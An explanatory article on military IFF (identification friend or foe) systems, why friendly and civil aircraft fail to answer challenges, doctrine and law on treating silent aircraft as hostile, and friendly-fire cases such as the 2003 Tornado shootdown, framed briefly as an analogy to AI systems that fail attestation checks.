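# Should silence count as hostility? Unanswered IFF challenges and failed attestation checks on AI systems

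## What does IFF ask, and why is an aircraft that does not answer left unidentified?

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft and ships when they are too far away to identify by sight. An interrogator sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on the friendly craft sends back a coded reply. British engineers built the first transponders around the start of the Second World War, and civil air traffic control later adopted the same method. A correct reply marks an aircraft as friendly. An aircraft that gives no reply, or a wrong one, remains unidentified because friendly aircraft, airliners and gliders also sometimes fail to reply correctly.

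People who let AI systems into their networks face a similar problem. Attestation is signed evidence of what hardware or software a system is running, which another party checks. When an AI system fails that check or has no evidence to offer, the network's operators have to decide whether it is harmful or only unverified.

In both settings, people can easily confuse the finding from a check, the label based on it, and the action someone then takes. "The aircraft did not reply" is a finding. "Hostile" and "unknown" are labels, and "unknown" means that nobody has shown a detected object to be friendly or hostile. Calling the aircraft on the radio, following it and shooting at it are actions. An operator can accept the finding and still choose the wrong label.

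### The challenge and the reply

Radar alone cannot tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. A radar set sends out pulses, picks up the echoes, and shows an object's direction and distance as a spot of light on a screen. A friendly bomber and an enemy bomber following it home make the same spot. IFF adds a second exchange to the radar echo. *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, describes the steps of this exchange for the Mark XII, a system that grew out of a 1963 effort to give all the American services a common design.

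The interrogator is normally synchronized with a search radar and points the same way. It transmits its challenge on 1,030 megahertz. A transponder that receives a valid challenge replies on 1,090 megahertz, in all directions, with a short train of pulses. The interrogator decodes the reply and draws a mark on the radar screen just behind the aircraft's echo. The pilot doesn't have to do anything as long as the transponder is on and set up correctly. One sweep of an ordinary search antenna may bring in 30 or 40 replies from a single aircraft, so one lost reply matters little.

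The transponder's reply depends on the mode, or type of challenge. Most modes involve no secret. In mode 3/A, which civil and military aircraft share, the transponder returns a four-digit number that the pilot has dialled in, usually on a controller's instructions. Mode C returns the altitude. Mode S gives each aircraft a fixed 24-bit address, according to the pilots' reference site Code7700. Modes 1 and 2 are military, but they also return a number someone has set to anyone who transmits the right kind of challenge. RF Cafe's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook*, which covers modes 1 to 4 and C, describes only mode 4, which is encrypted, as a true test of friend or foe.

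In mode 4, the challenge itself is encrypted. The interrogator's computer builds it from four synchronising pulses and up to 32 information pulses, using the key of the day. The transponder's computer holds the same key. If it verifies the challenge, it generates a three-pulse reply with matching coded timing, which the interrogator decodes and shows as a single slash on the screen.

Mode 5, the replacement for mode 4, does the same job with newer cryptography. Mode 4 codes changed once a day, while mode 5 codes change every few seconds, according to an Asia Times article based on interviews with staff at the manufacturer, Raytheon. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, says the Pentagon office in charge stopped generating mode 4 keys in June 2020. Mode 4 is therefore becoming obsolete, but its public manuals give useful detail about how a system of this kind fails.

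| Mode | Users | What a reply contains | Needs a secret key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Two-digit code, often for the mission (32 possible) | No |
| 2 | Military | Four-digit code for one particular aircraft or ship (4,096 possible) | No |
| 3/A | Civil and military | Four-digit code for air traffic control (4,096 possible) | No |
| C | Civil and military | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet | No |
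| S | Civil and military | Fixed 24-bit address and other data | No |
| 4 | Military | Three pulses with coded timing | Yes |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted identity and position data | Yes |

An airliner doesn't carry the encrypted equipment needed to answer a mode 4 or mode 5 challenge, so it won't reply even if its transponder is working perfectly and answering every controller along the route. Mode 4 has no civil equivalent, and mode 5 is for military use only, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* (2014) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The Navy's training manual describes a similar effect in the older modes. When an interrogator alternates between mode 1 and mode 3/A, a commercial aircraft replies only to the mode 3/A challenges, leaving gaps where the mode 1 replies would go. Operators learned to regard these gaps as normal.

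### What a reply proves

An IFF reply is useful only to the extent that it is hard to fake. In 1939 the US Navy mounted metal rods on a rotating pole above a destroyer, which marked the ship as friendly by making its radar echo swell and shrink. The method worked, but an enemy could easily have copied it, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). German and Japanese engineers soon had some success with airborne sets that answered American challenges, according to ibiblio's *General IFF Principles*, a US Navy text from the war years. The Navy responded by switching between six reply codes on a timetable, an idea that encryption takes much further. For example, code 3 might be the password from midnight until six in the morning and code 6 from then until noon.

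The test is lopsided because an aircraft needs a working transponder and the current key to reply correctly, but needs nothing to stay silent. The side that issues the keys guards them. An enemy bomber will not reply, but neither will a friendly fighter with a blown fuse or an airliner challenged on the military modes. A correct reply therefore rules out nearly everyone except friends. The exception is an enemy using captured equipment, which is why wartime transponders carried a thermite charge that went off in a crash. Silence rules out only those friends who have a working set, the right key, a clear signal path and the transponder switched on.

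US Army manuals for missile crews treat an aircraft that does not answer as unidentified. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, has its own small interrogator. The chapter on it, hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, gives only two possible results, friendly and unknown. The system "does not identify hostile aerial platforms".

*FM 44-46*, an Army manual archived by the Federation of American Scientists, describes what a gunner hears after pressing the switch to challenge an aircraft. A mode 3 reply produces a beep of a second and a half, which means only "possible friend". This caution is sensible because a mode 3 code contains no secret. A string of short beeps means the aircraft is unknown, and there is no tone that means "enemy". If the gunner hears nothing, the interrogator is faulty or unplugged from the weapon.

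### How friends and bystanders fall silent

The simplest reason an aircraft does not answer is a broken transponder. Colby (1972) reported field tests by Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, which used a nearby antenna to check transponders installed in parked aircraft that were in ordinary use. Of 504 sets in general aviation aircraft (private and other non-airline flying), 31 did not work, or about 6 percent. Two of 17 military sets and 1 of 28 airline sets also failed, but those samples are too small to support a rate. The equipment is also half a century old. Wartime sets were less reliable. According to the Navy text on ibiblio, only about 80 percent worked correctly all of the time, even though they were inspected after every flight.

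Pilots often could not tell whether their transponder was working. The wartime set had no indicator light, only a socket for earphones, and silence in the earphones could mean either that the set had failed or that nobody was challenging it.

Problems with keys can also leave an aircraft unidentified. jproc.ca's *KIR-1A/TSEC* describes how technicians loaded the mode 4 code for the day. They set it by hand on a device with 64 metal pins and pushed it into the computer on each aircraft. A former technician recalled there that one shift in the 1970s had to load about 20 Phantom jets every day, reaching up past other equipment without being able to see what they were doing. Opening the loading door erased the code. Each load held settings for the current day and the next, so that a crew in the air at midnight Greenwich time could change to the new one by turning a switch. A crew that forgot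 to do so would have been flying with the previous day's key.

An aircraft with yesterday's key loaded sends no answer to a mode 4 challenge. The transponder's computer first checks whether the challenge is genuine, which stops an enemy from drawing out replies with a fake one. If the challenge fails, the computer issues a "disparity" signal that blocks the transmitter. Today's valid challenge fails this check when yesterday's key is loaded, so the transponder does not reply to a friendly interrogator. The cockpit caution light comes on when a valid challenge has produced neither a reply nor a disparity signal, so it stays off in this case. *Identification Equipment* stresses that a wrong day's code does not light the lamp.

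The unencrypted modes behave differently, because the transponder sends whatever number is on its dials. A ship's operator can set the display to draw a thick mark for replies that match the expected code and a thin slash for all other well-formed replies, so the operator can see when a number is wrong. Here, a "silent reply" means no answer, and an "invalid reply" means an answer that fails the check. A friend who has made an honest mistake may produce either, depending on the equipment. The Army gunner could not tell them apart, because the string of short beeps described in FAS's manual can mean either an incorrect reply or no reply.

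Sometimes the signal does not get through even though the equipment and the key are both fine. The structure of an aircraft or a ship can block transmissions in some directions. A later American transponder used two antennas on aircraft instead of one, to reduce the number of replies lost because of the aircraft's angle. Signals also fade in particular zones, and these zones differ between IFF and radar, so an operator may see a strong radar echo but get no IFF reply. The wartime advice was to keep challenging, since a "bogey" (an unidentified aircraft) might be identified as friendly once it left the fade zone.

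Pilots may also choose not to reply. The enemy can pick up a transponder's radio reply, so crews near hostile forces sometimes disable their transponders, as Asia Times reported. Peacetime rules also allow US aircraft on sensitive defence, intelligence or police missions to switch off ADS-B Out with official authorisation. ADS-B Out is a separate system that broadcasts an aircraft's position without waiting for a challenge.

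The fault may also lie with the challenger. In 2013 the American services and their allies tested mode 5 together off the US East Coast. DOT&E reported that the Navy's Aegis system, which controls air defence on many of its warships, could not come online at the start because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. An interrogator with the wrong key would be worse in one respect, because by the logic of mode 4 every friendly transponder in range would reject its challenges. None would reply, even though nothing was wrong on any of the aircraft.

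### Civil aircraft that carry no transponder

The largest group of innocent aircraft that do not answer has no faulty equipment. Section 91.215 of the US federal aviation regulations, published online in the eCFR, requires a transponder only in certain airspace. This includes Class A, B and C airspace, which is broadly the high-altitude airspace and the areas around busier airports. It also includes everything up to 10,000 feet within 30 nautical miles of a list of major airports, and most of the sky above 10,000 feet over the 48 contiguous states. A private pilot who stays low over farmland, well away from the listed airports, does not need a transponder.

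Some aircraft may fly without a transponder even in parts of that airspace. The rule exempts balloons, gliders, and aircraft that were never certified with an engine-driven electrical system. AOPA, the American pilots' association, gives the Piper Cub, a light aeroplane, as an example. Aircraft like it are exempt because they have no generator to keep a transponder running. Exempt aircraft may fly within 30 miles of a major airport if they stay out of Class A, B and C airspace and below a set height. They may also fly above 10,000 feet outside Class A. According to the handbook on RF Cafe, a fair share of light aircraft have no altitude-reporting transponder because of the cost.

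Under the same section, a pilot whose transponder has failed may ask air traffic control at any time for permission to continue to the destination or to a place that can repair it. The pilot of an aircraft that was never fitted with one must ask at least an hour ahead. By contrast, operators of drones flying under these rules must keep their transponders off unless they have filed a flight plan and stay in two-way contact with controllers, or have special authorisation.

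The exemptions also apply at the border, where the military has most reason to want an answer. The United States maintains an air defence identification zone around its edges, in which civil aircraft have to identify themselves. Section 99.13 of the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires aircraft crossing the zone on the way in or out to have a transponder, but it exempts balloons, gliders and aircraft without engine-driven electrical systems, as the inland rule does.

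### When the Navy taught that silence meant enemy

American sailors learned something different in the 1940s. According to the wartime text on ibiblio, enemy aircraft had no IFF set, so an operator could identify them as hostile by the missing signal. Submarine hunters were to carry through their attack if they got no reply. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a postwar Navy textbook, suggested that the word "foe" was superfluous in the system's name, because a foe is "identified by his lack of identification". If an aircraft sent no reply, or the wrong one, the ship had to assume it was an enemy and defend itself.

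The doctrine worked only if every friendly aircraft in the area carried a working IFF set and every other aircraft was an enemy. For a carrier group in mid-Pacific, that was a reasonable approximation. According to a Navy text on ibiblio, all naval aircraft except trainers carried IFF, as did commercial aircraft flying transport under Navy contract. Another text on ibiblio says identification by elimination is possible if there is definite knowledge of where all friendly units are and what they intend to do, which is a lot to know in the middle of a battle.

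Britain had been through the same reasoning before IFF was in general use. While the Royal Air Force was purely on the defensive, its fighters rarely strayed far from home, and radar operators could assume anything coming across the Channel was German. The radar still worked as well as before, but that assumption failed once British bombers began returning across the Channel and German aircraft slipped in behind them.

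The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends heavily on how many of the aircraft present are enemies. As a rough example, suppose that 80 percent of friendly sets are working at a given moment, as in the wartime figure (the Navy's own wording was a little vaguer), and that no enemy can fake a reply. If 100 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft approach a ship, 120 will be silent, and 100 of those will be enemies. A gunner who treats silence as hostile is right five times in six. If only two enemies approach with the 100 friendly aircraft, 22 will be silent and 20 of those will be friendly, so the same rule is wrong ten times in eleven.

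By 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had drawn the same conclusion from the Gulf War. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* says that where the United States dominates the air, a random unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, so a failure to answer IFF "will probably not be justification to fire". With civil traffic, which the wartime texts barely consider, the population of aircraft is no longer closed at all.

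In practice, the wartime Navy made some allowance for friendly aircraft that did not answer, even though its doctrine treated silence as hostile. The same text that tells operators to read silence that way says a few pages later that some apparent enemies are friendly aircraft whose IFF sets have failed, and that naval gunners had shot down American aircraft that failed to show IFF. A companion text on ibiblio describes what a crew with battle damage could do instead, such as approach by the prescribed route, or answer a voice call by circling or changing course on request.

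Traces of the old teaching lasted into the Mark XII era. *Identification Equipment* counts an aircraft that does not respond as "unknown" or "hostile", and the chapter's introduction does not say which. IFF cannot settle this. The Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of its 1993 study, that the choice comes from the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when to fire. The Navy manual recommends challenging an assumed hostile at least twice, once on detection and again just before weapons release, which implies that the first silence does not prove the aircraft is hostile.

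### The last challenge before firing

Mode 5 builds that second challenge into the equipment. Radio silence is an unusual cause of a missing reply because the transponder works and holds the right key, so it can be designed to answer when necessary. Shortly before firing, an aircraft, ship or missile battery can send a special format that DOT&E calls a lethal interrogation. A mode 5 transponder replies to it even when the crew has left the set in standby. The reply briefly reveals the friendly aircraft's presence, but this is a much smaller risk than being hit by a missile from its own side. Because mode 5 encrypts its challenges, an enemy should not be able to use the same format to find aircraft that are hiding.

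After the 2013 exercise, DOT&E found that both Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system needed to improve their use of the feature, and the services planned software changes.

Even when it works, the last challenge rules out only one innocent reason for silence. A burned-out transponder or a blocked antenna can still prevent a reply, and an airliner has no mode 5 equipment to reply with. Joe Beissner, a former F-15E crew member who went to work for Raytheon, told Asia Times that a crew now needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before it can engage. An unanswered challenge meets only the first requirement. Evidence of hostility has to come from another source, such as a radar track that began at an enemy airfield or the distinctive flicker that a particular type of jet engine produces in a radar echo.

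## When may forces attack an aircraft that has not identified itself?

US forces may fire on an unidentified aircraft if it attacks them, if it shows that it is about to, or if their commander has declared the airspace "weapons free". They may also judge it hostile for breaking the local flying rules. Otherwise they normally have to hold their fire. Whether they may attack an aircraft labelled "unknown" can therefore depend on where it is.

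ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) lists the radio code words that the US services share. Aircrew call a "bogey" a "bandit" only after somebody has positively identified it as an enemy, and calling it a bandit does not authorize anyone to shoot at it.

### Positive and procedural identification

The main American doctrine on these decisions is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). A new edition followed on 6 April 2023. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only one resulting change to the definition of combat identification, which replaced "attaining" with "achieving".

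The 2017 edition describes two main ways to identify an aircraft. One is positive identification, which relies on evidence about the aircraft itself. This evidence can be an IFF reply, a sighting, a sensor signature, or a radar track that began at a known airfield. It can also be a radar contact that matches a position report sent by a control agency over an authenticated voice channel. Forces therefore have other ways to identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

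Procedural identification relies on an aircraft's behaviour. Commanders publish routes, heights, headings and times for friendly aircraft, and operators assume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly. If an aircraft breaks these rules and nobody has positively identified it by other means, operators may, but need not, assume that it is hostile. This goes much further than the Army gunner's tones, which could only mean "friendly" or "unknown".

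An aircraft that cannot answer a challenge can still signal that it is friendly by following an agreed procedure. A bomber with a burned-out transponder, for example, can return along the agreed corridor at the agreed height. If the same damage has also knocked out its navigation equipment, it may miss the corridor as well as fail the challenge, even though it is not hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to prepare procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves.

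An enemy can also follow the rules. It can soon work out where the corridors are by watching friendly aircraft, so commanders must move the corridors frequently, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. Moving a corridor has the same drawback as changing the day's code, because a crew that missed the update will fly the old route and look like an intruder.

The same study describes missile engagement zones, strips of airspace from which commanders exclude all friendly aircraft. Missile crews could treat anything that entered as hostile. This exclusion recreates the conditions the wartime Navy had in mid-Pacific, where almost every silent aircraft was an enemy. But a lost friendly crew or a stray private pilot can still enter the zone and be mistaken for an enemy, so the rule is only as reliable as the exclusion.

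Civil air routes limit what commanders can infer from an aircraft's position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that civilian aircraft may use international air corridors, even when an adversary operates them, until the responsible authority closes the route and issues a notice to pilots. Many small friendly military drones have no IFF and look the same as the enemy's, so their own side relies heavily on procedures to tell them apart.

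Operators can also assign one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs call this "guilt by association" and warn that it can expose friendly aircraft to attack or protect enemy ones. Treating the whole group as friendly would have protected the German aircraft that slipped in behind returning British bombers.

### From identification to permission to fire

Operators sort radar tracks with an identification matrix, a set of branching questions that leads to a label such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A simple matrix might ask whether the aircraft has answered a mode 5 challenge, then whether it is in an assigned corridor, then where it took off. Operators keep applying the matrix while the aircraft remains in the area, so its label can change. An aircraft that fails the friendly tests isn't automatically labelled hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff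 call for a further assessment of its position, the rules of engagement and the weapons status in force.

Commanders can rewrite the matrix when the equipment behind it stops working. ALSA's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) suggested changing the matrix and the rules of engagement, using data links more, and redrawing engagement zones if mode 4, then the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft, became impaired. This makes sense because if a fault silences every friendly transponder in the region, an unanswered challenge no longer helps to separate friends from enemies.

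After operators label a track, US doctrine still requires separate permission to act on that label. Identification authority is the power to assign the label. Commit authority allows a headquarters to prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile unit to track the target. Engagement authority allows it to order the attack. A unit that has prepared to fire still needs engagement authority, and even a unit that holds both powers must decide separately to engage.

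A commander may let junior officers launch fighters but keep the decision to shoot, to prevent them from escalating a conflict by accident. The level of command that makes this decision also depends on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs, short-range units may decide for themselves to engage cruise missiles and drones, but a sector commander or someone more senior normally decides whether to engage enemy aircraft. Units have less time to ask for permission when the target is a cruise missile, and it has no crew who could be killed by mistake.

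These safeguards weaken when a missile unit loses all contact with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for engagements, under the rules and weapons status last in force. Automation can also remove a check, because the Patriot missile system and Aegis warships can assign identities automatically, with "no man in the loop". This saves time in a crowded sky, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians.

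### Accepting a weaker identification

The Joint Chiefs define combat identification as characterising an object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". The accuracy required depends on the consequences of a mistake. They give the example of a defence facing many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles at once, some perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction. The commander may then accept weaker identification, and a greater risk of hitting friendly aircraft, to reduce the chance that an attacker gets through to its target.

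In the earlier example, two of the 22 silent aircraft were enemies, so a gunner who fires at one at random has a one in eleven chance of choosing an enemy. If every shot succeeds and the only alternative is to let the aircraft through, firing does less harm on average only when a missed attacker would do more than ten times as much harm as the loss of a friendly aircraft. An aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon towards a city would easily pass that threshold, but a fighter carrying one small bomb might not.

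The chance that the aircraft is an enemy is one in eleven in both cases. Higher stakes can justify firing on weak evidence, but they do not make the evidence stronger. A commander who accepts this risk should know that most of the aircraft shot down would be friendly, and calling all 22 "hostile" would hide that.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

Weapons control status is the standing permission a commander gives to fighters and air defence units. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three levels, using "ROE" for rules of engagement.

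| Status | Definition | May a unit fire on an aircraft labelled "unknown"? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Units may engage "any target not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE" | Yes |
| Weapons tight | "Units may only fire on targets identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE" | Only in self-defence |
| Weapons hold | "Units may only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority" | Only in self-defence or on a specific order |

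Weapons tight is the normal status, and under it the label "unknown" protects an aircraft. Under weapons free, the rule about labels is still correct but no longer protects the pilot, because the missile crew can fire at an aircraft the operator still labels "unknown" without anyone claiming that silence proves hostility.

Read literally, the weapons free definition also permits attacks on some aircraft that have followed every procedure. A friendly crew whose transponder has failed may be in the right corridor at the right time, but that identifies them only procedurally, and the definition excludes only aircraft positively identified as friendly. The rules of engagement in force may still protect such a crew.

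Under weapons tight, forces may fire only at targets identified as hostile, but the rules of engagement may allow procedural identification. A silent aircraft that strays from its route can then go from "unknown" to "hostile" without doing anything aggressive. The protection that weapons tight gives therefore depends on how readily operators label aircraft hostile.

Commanders can limit a weapons control status to one area, period or type of weapon. They might declare weapons free around important government buildings and weapons tight or weapons hold everywhere else. They also issue air defence warnings. White means an attack is improbable, yellow means it is probable, and red means it is imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against automatically tying a specific action to a change of warning, so a red warning need not make the airspace weapons free.

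Patriot crews were on weapons hold against aircraft throughout the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, no ground unit shot down a friendly aircraft, despite numerous violations of the Army's air defence areas. If crews had treated every violation as hostile, they might have killed many of their own side's pilots. But the restriction also left Patriot with almost no part in defending against aircraft. The coalition could accept this because it controlled the air, but the same restriction would be much more dangerous against an enemy with a strong air force.

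### Requiring evidence of hostility

Some forces follow a stricter practice than weapons tight requires. They use the two-part test that Joe Beissner described, which requires both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile". Repeated unanswered challenges cannot satisfy the second part.

In the early 1990s, the US Air Force typically set the Patriot missile's rules of engagement in joint operations, and it similarly wanted positive hostile identification before a battery could fire. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* notes that Patriot batteries could not make such an identification themselves and had to wait for a higher headquarters to send it. In a large battle, the messages could overload the data networks and arrive late.

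Evidence of hostility can also go out of date. A radar aircraft may track a fighter as it takes off from an enemy airfield and then lose it behind mountains. When an echo appears again, the radar cannot show whether it comes from the same fighter. The track may also merge with a friendly one when the two aircraft fly close together. An operator who keeps the hostile label after either event is guessing which aircraft is which.

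The 132nd Virtual Wing's *Special Instructions (SPINS)* sets out a version of the two-part test in detail. The group flies combat simulators as a hobby, so its rules are only weak evidence of what real air forces do. In the document, "spades" means a contact has given none of the required IFF replies, and "outlaw" means it came from a known enemy area or airfield. "Hostile" means an identified enemy that the rules of engagement also permit forces to shoot.

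That last definition combines a label with a permission, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat as separate steps. An officer who hears "hostile" could take it to mean "this is an enemy" or "you may fire". The Joint Chiefs warn that the terms forces use to authorise weapons differ subtly, and urge commanders to agree on them and rehearse them before anyone has to decide.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

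Self-defence can justify firing under any weapons status, whether or not the aircraft has been identified. Under the US standing rules of engagement, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they must protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of these. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so a crew need not wait until an attack has begun.

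The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe self-defence as both a right and an obligation of unit commanders. They also say forces should try to calm the situation if they have time, and should use no more force than they need to respond decisively.

A hostile act is usually easy to recognise, but hostile intent is harder because forces have to infer it from the aircraft's behaviour. A warship's crew might detect a targeting radar locked on to their ship, or see an aircraft turn towards them and descend, though the aircraft could also be starting an ordinary landing approach. An unanswered radio warning adds little evidence of hostile intent if the pilot is listening on another frequency or has no working radio.

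Written rules leave much of the decision to attack to the person on the spot. A U.S. Naval Institute article about an incident involving US Navy F-14 fighters near Libya argued that rules of engagement "seldom, if ever, will draw an absolute line". The lead pilot took more care than the rules required, partly because the distance to the other aircraft allowed it.

### The law on doubt

In peacetime, the main rule is Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If states intercept one, they must not endanger the people on board or the safety of the aircraft. Member states adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and it came into force in 1998.

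Article 3 bis also allows a state to order a civil aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission. The aircraft must obey, but the article does not lift the ban on weapons if it disobeys. The article preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, which include self-defence against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far the right of self-defence reaches, for example when hijackers may be about to crash an airliner into a city.

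The article protects civil aircraft but has no rule for what to do when nobody knows whether an aircraft is civil. The convention also leaves states at war free to act as belligerents, so the law of armed conflict matters more once fighting begins.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether that person is one. Under Article 52, if forces doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a home or school, is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian.

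Lawyers disagree about how these presumptions apply to an unidentified aircraft. An airliner normally serves civilian purposes, but a radar echo could be an airliner or a bomber. On a narrow reading, Article 52 covers doubt about how people are using a known civilian object, but not doubt about what the object is. A broader reading starts from the people aboard, whom Article 50 presumes to be civilians when their status is uncertain.

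The Protocol's scope is also disputed. Article 49 applies these protections to air attacks that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leaves the existing law of air warfare unchanged. A fight between two aircraft over the open sea may therefore fall outside the presumption. Article 57 still requires forces to take all reasonable precautions in air operations to avoid civilian deaths.

Governments differ on how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that this presumption applied only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, and early editions of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The July 2023 revision tells commanders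 to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Experts convened by Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research wrote the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), which presumes, in case of doubt, that a civilian airliner is not contributing to military action. Under the manual, an airliner does not lose its protection merely by entering an exclusion zone. The manual does not bind states, but it conflicts with any practice of treating every aircraft in an exclusion zone as an enemy.

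Declaring weapons free does not suspend the law of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require rules of engagement to comply with it. A missile crew with good reason to think a silent aircraft is an airliner may not attack it merely because the commander has declared weapons free.

### Intercepting a silent civil aircraft

In peacetime, a defender often has time to send a fighter to look at the aircraft. The FAA's *National Security and Interception Procedures*, guidance for pilots from the US civil aviation regulator, describes how an interception can be used to identify an aircraft, track or inspect it, make contact, or turn it away. An interception does not mean that anyone has judged the aircraft hostile.

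1. **Approach.** The fighters, usually a pair, come up from behind and keep a safe distance.
2. **Look.** One moves only as close as its pilot needs to identify the aircraft and gather information. It may fly past while doing so.
3. **Signal.** The interceptor normally takes a position slightly above, ahead and to the left, and rocks its wings. At night it also flashes its navigation lights. This means "You have been intercepted. Follow me."
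4. **Escort.** The other pilot rocks the aircraft's wings in reply and follows. To direct it to an airport, the interceptor circles the field, lowers its landing gear and flies over the runway.

An interceptor pilot who sees a small private aeroplane with civil markings can positively identify it without a transponder reply. The interception signals are visual, so they also work if the aircraft's radio has failed. An intercepted pilot with a working radio should call on an emergency frequency, and one with a transponder should normally set it to the emergency code 7700.

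If the aircraft ignores the signals, the interceptor may cross its path, staying at least 500 feet away and turning in the direction the pilot should take. On a second pass, it may release flares as a warning. The FAA tells pilots that "Noncompliance may result in the use of force", but it does not set a point at which force becomes automatic.

An intercepted crew that looked uncooperative on radar can also use the aircraft's lights to explain why they are not following, without a radio or transponder. Switching all available lights on and off at regular intervals means "Cannot comply", while flashing them irregularly means the aircraft is in distress. The interceptor acknowledges either message with an abrupt climbing turn away.

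All this takes time, and an aircraft flying at 600 miles an hour covers 50 miles in five minutes. If no fighter is close enough to reach it, the crew of a warship or missile battery must judge it from their sensors and any radio reply. The FAA also warns that interceptions when forces are on higher alert are very different from those in peacetime.

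## What has happened when silence or a wrong code was misread?

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army missile crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether an aircraft whose transponder had not answered their challenge was hostile. They fired, killing two British airmen who were returning to base in a Tornado strike aircraft. Investigators of this and three other shootdowns found that identification had failed at a different point each time.

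### A fault the Tornado's crew could not see

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the crew and ground staff had made the usual checks (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The encrypted mode 4 reply worked when ground crew tested it before engine start. An RAF missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and some such failures gave the crew no warning.

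The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The computer based this classification on the Tornado's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

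The missile label did more harm than "unknown" would have done. A missile has no transponder, so a crew would expect it not to answer a challenge. Once the crew believed they were facing a missile, they could fire in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew followed the rules of engagement, but the rules made it too easy to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

The crew had few other sources to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. They also had no codes loaded for mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted this as a contributory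 factor, although mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer it despite the fault.

The Tornado was also returning at the published speeds and heights, which should have helped to identify it. There was a separate procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew could not use it without knowing about the failure. If the battery had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, which might have saved the crew. But Patriot crews had trained to engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

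### A warship that could not read the replies

In the case of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, the challenger's own IFF equipment was faulty. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the ship was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. It fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered both. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

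The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF system at various times showed stale data, left out mode 5 replies or failed to match IFF data with the tracks the ship shared with other units. Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had also been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times, it was down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shooting.

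The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over in the ship's control room while the jets were on their way back, and that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts. A Stinger gunner whose interrogator has failed has some sign of the fault, because he hears no tone. The Gettysburg's operators believed their equipment was working, so they had no reason to blame it for a missing reply.

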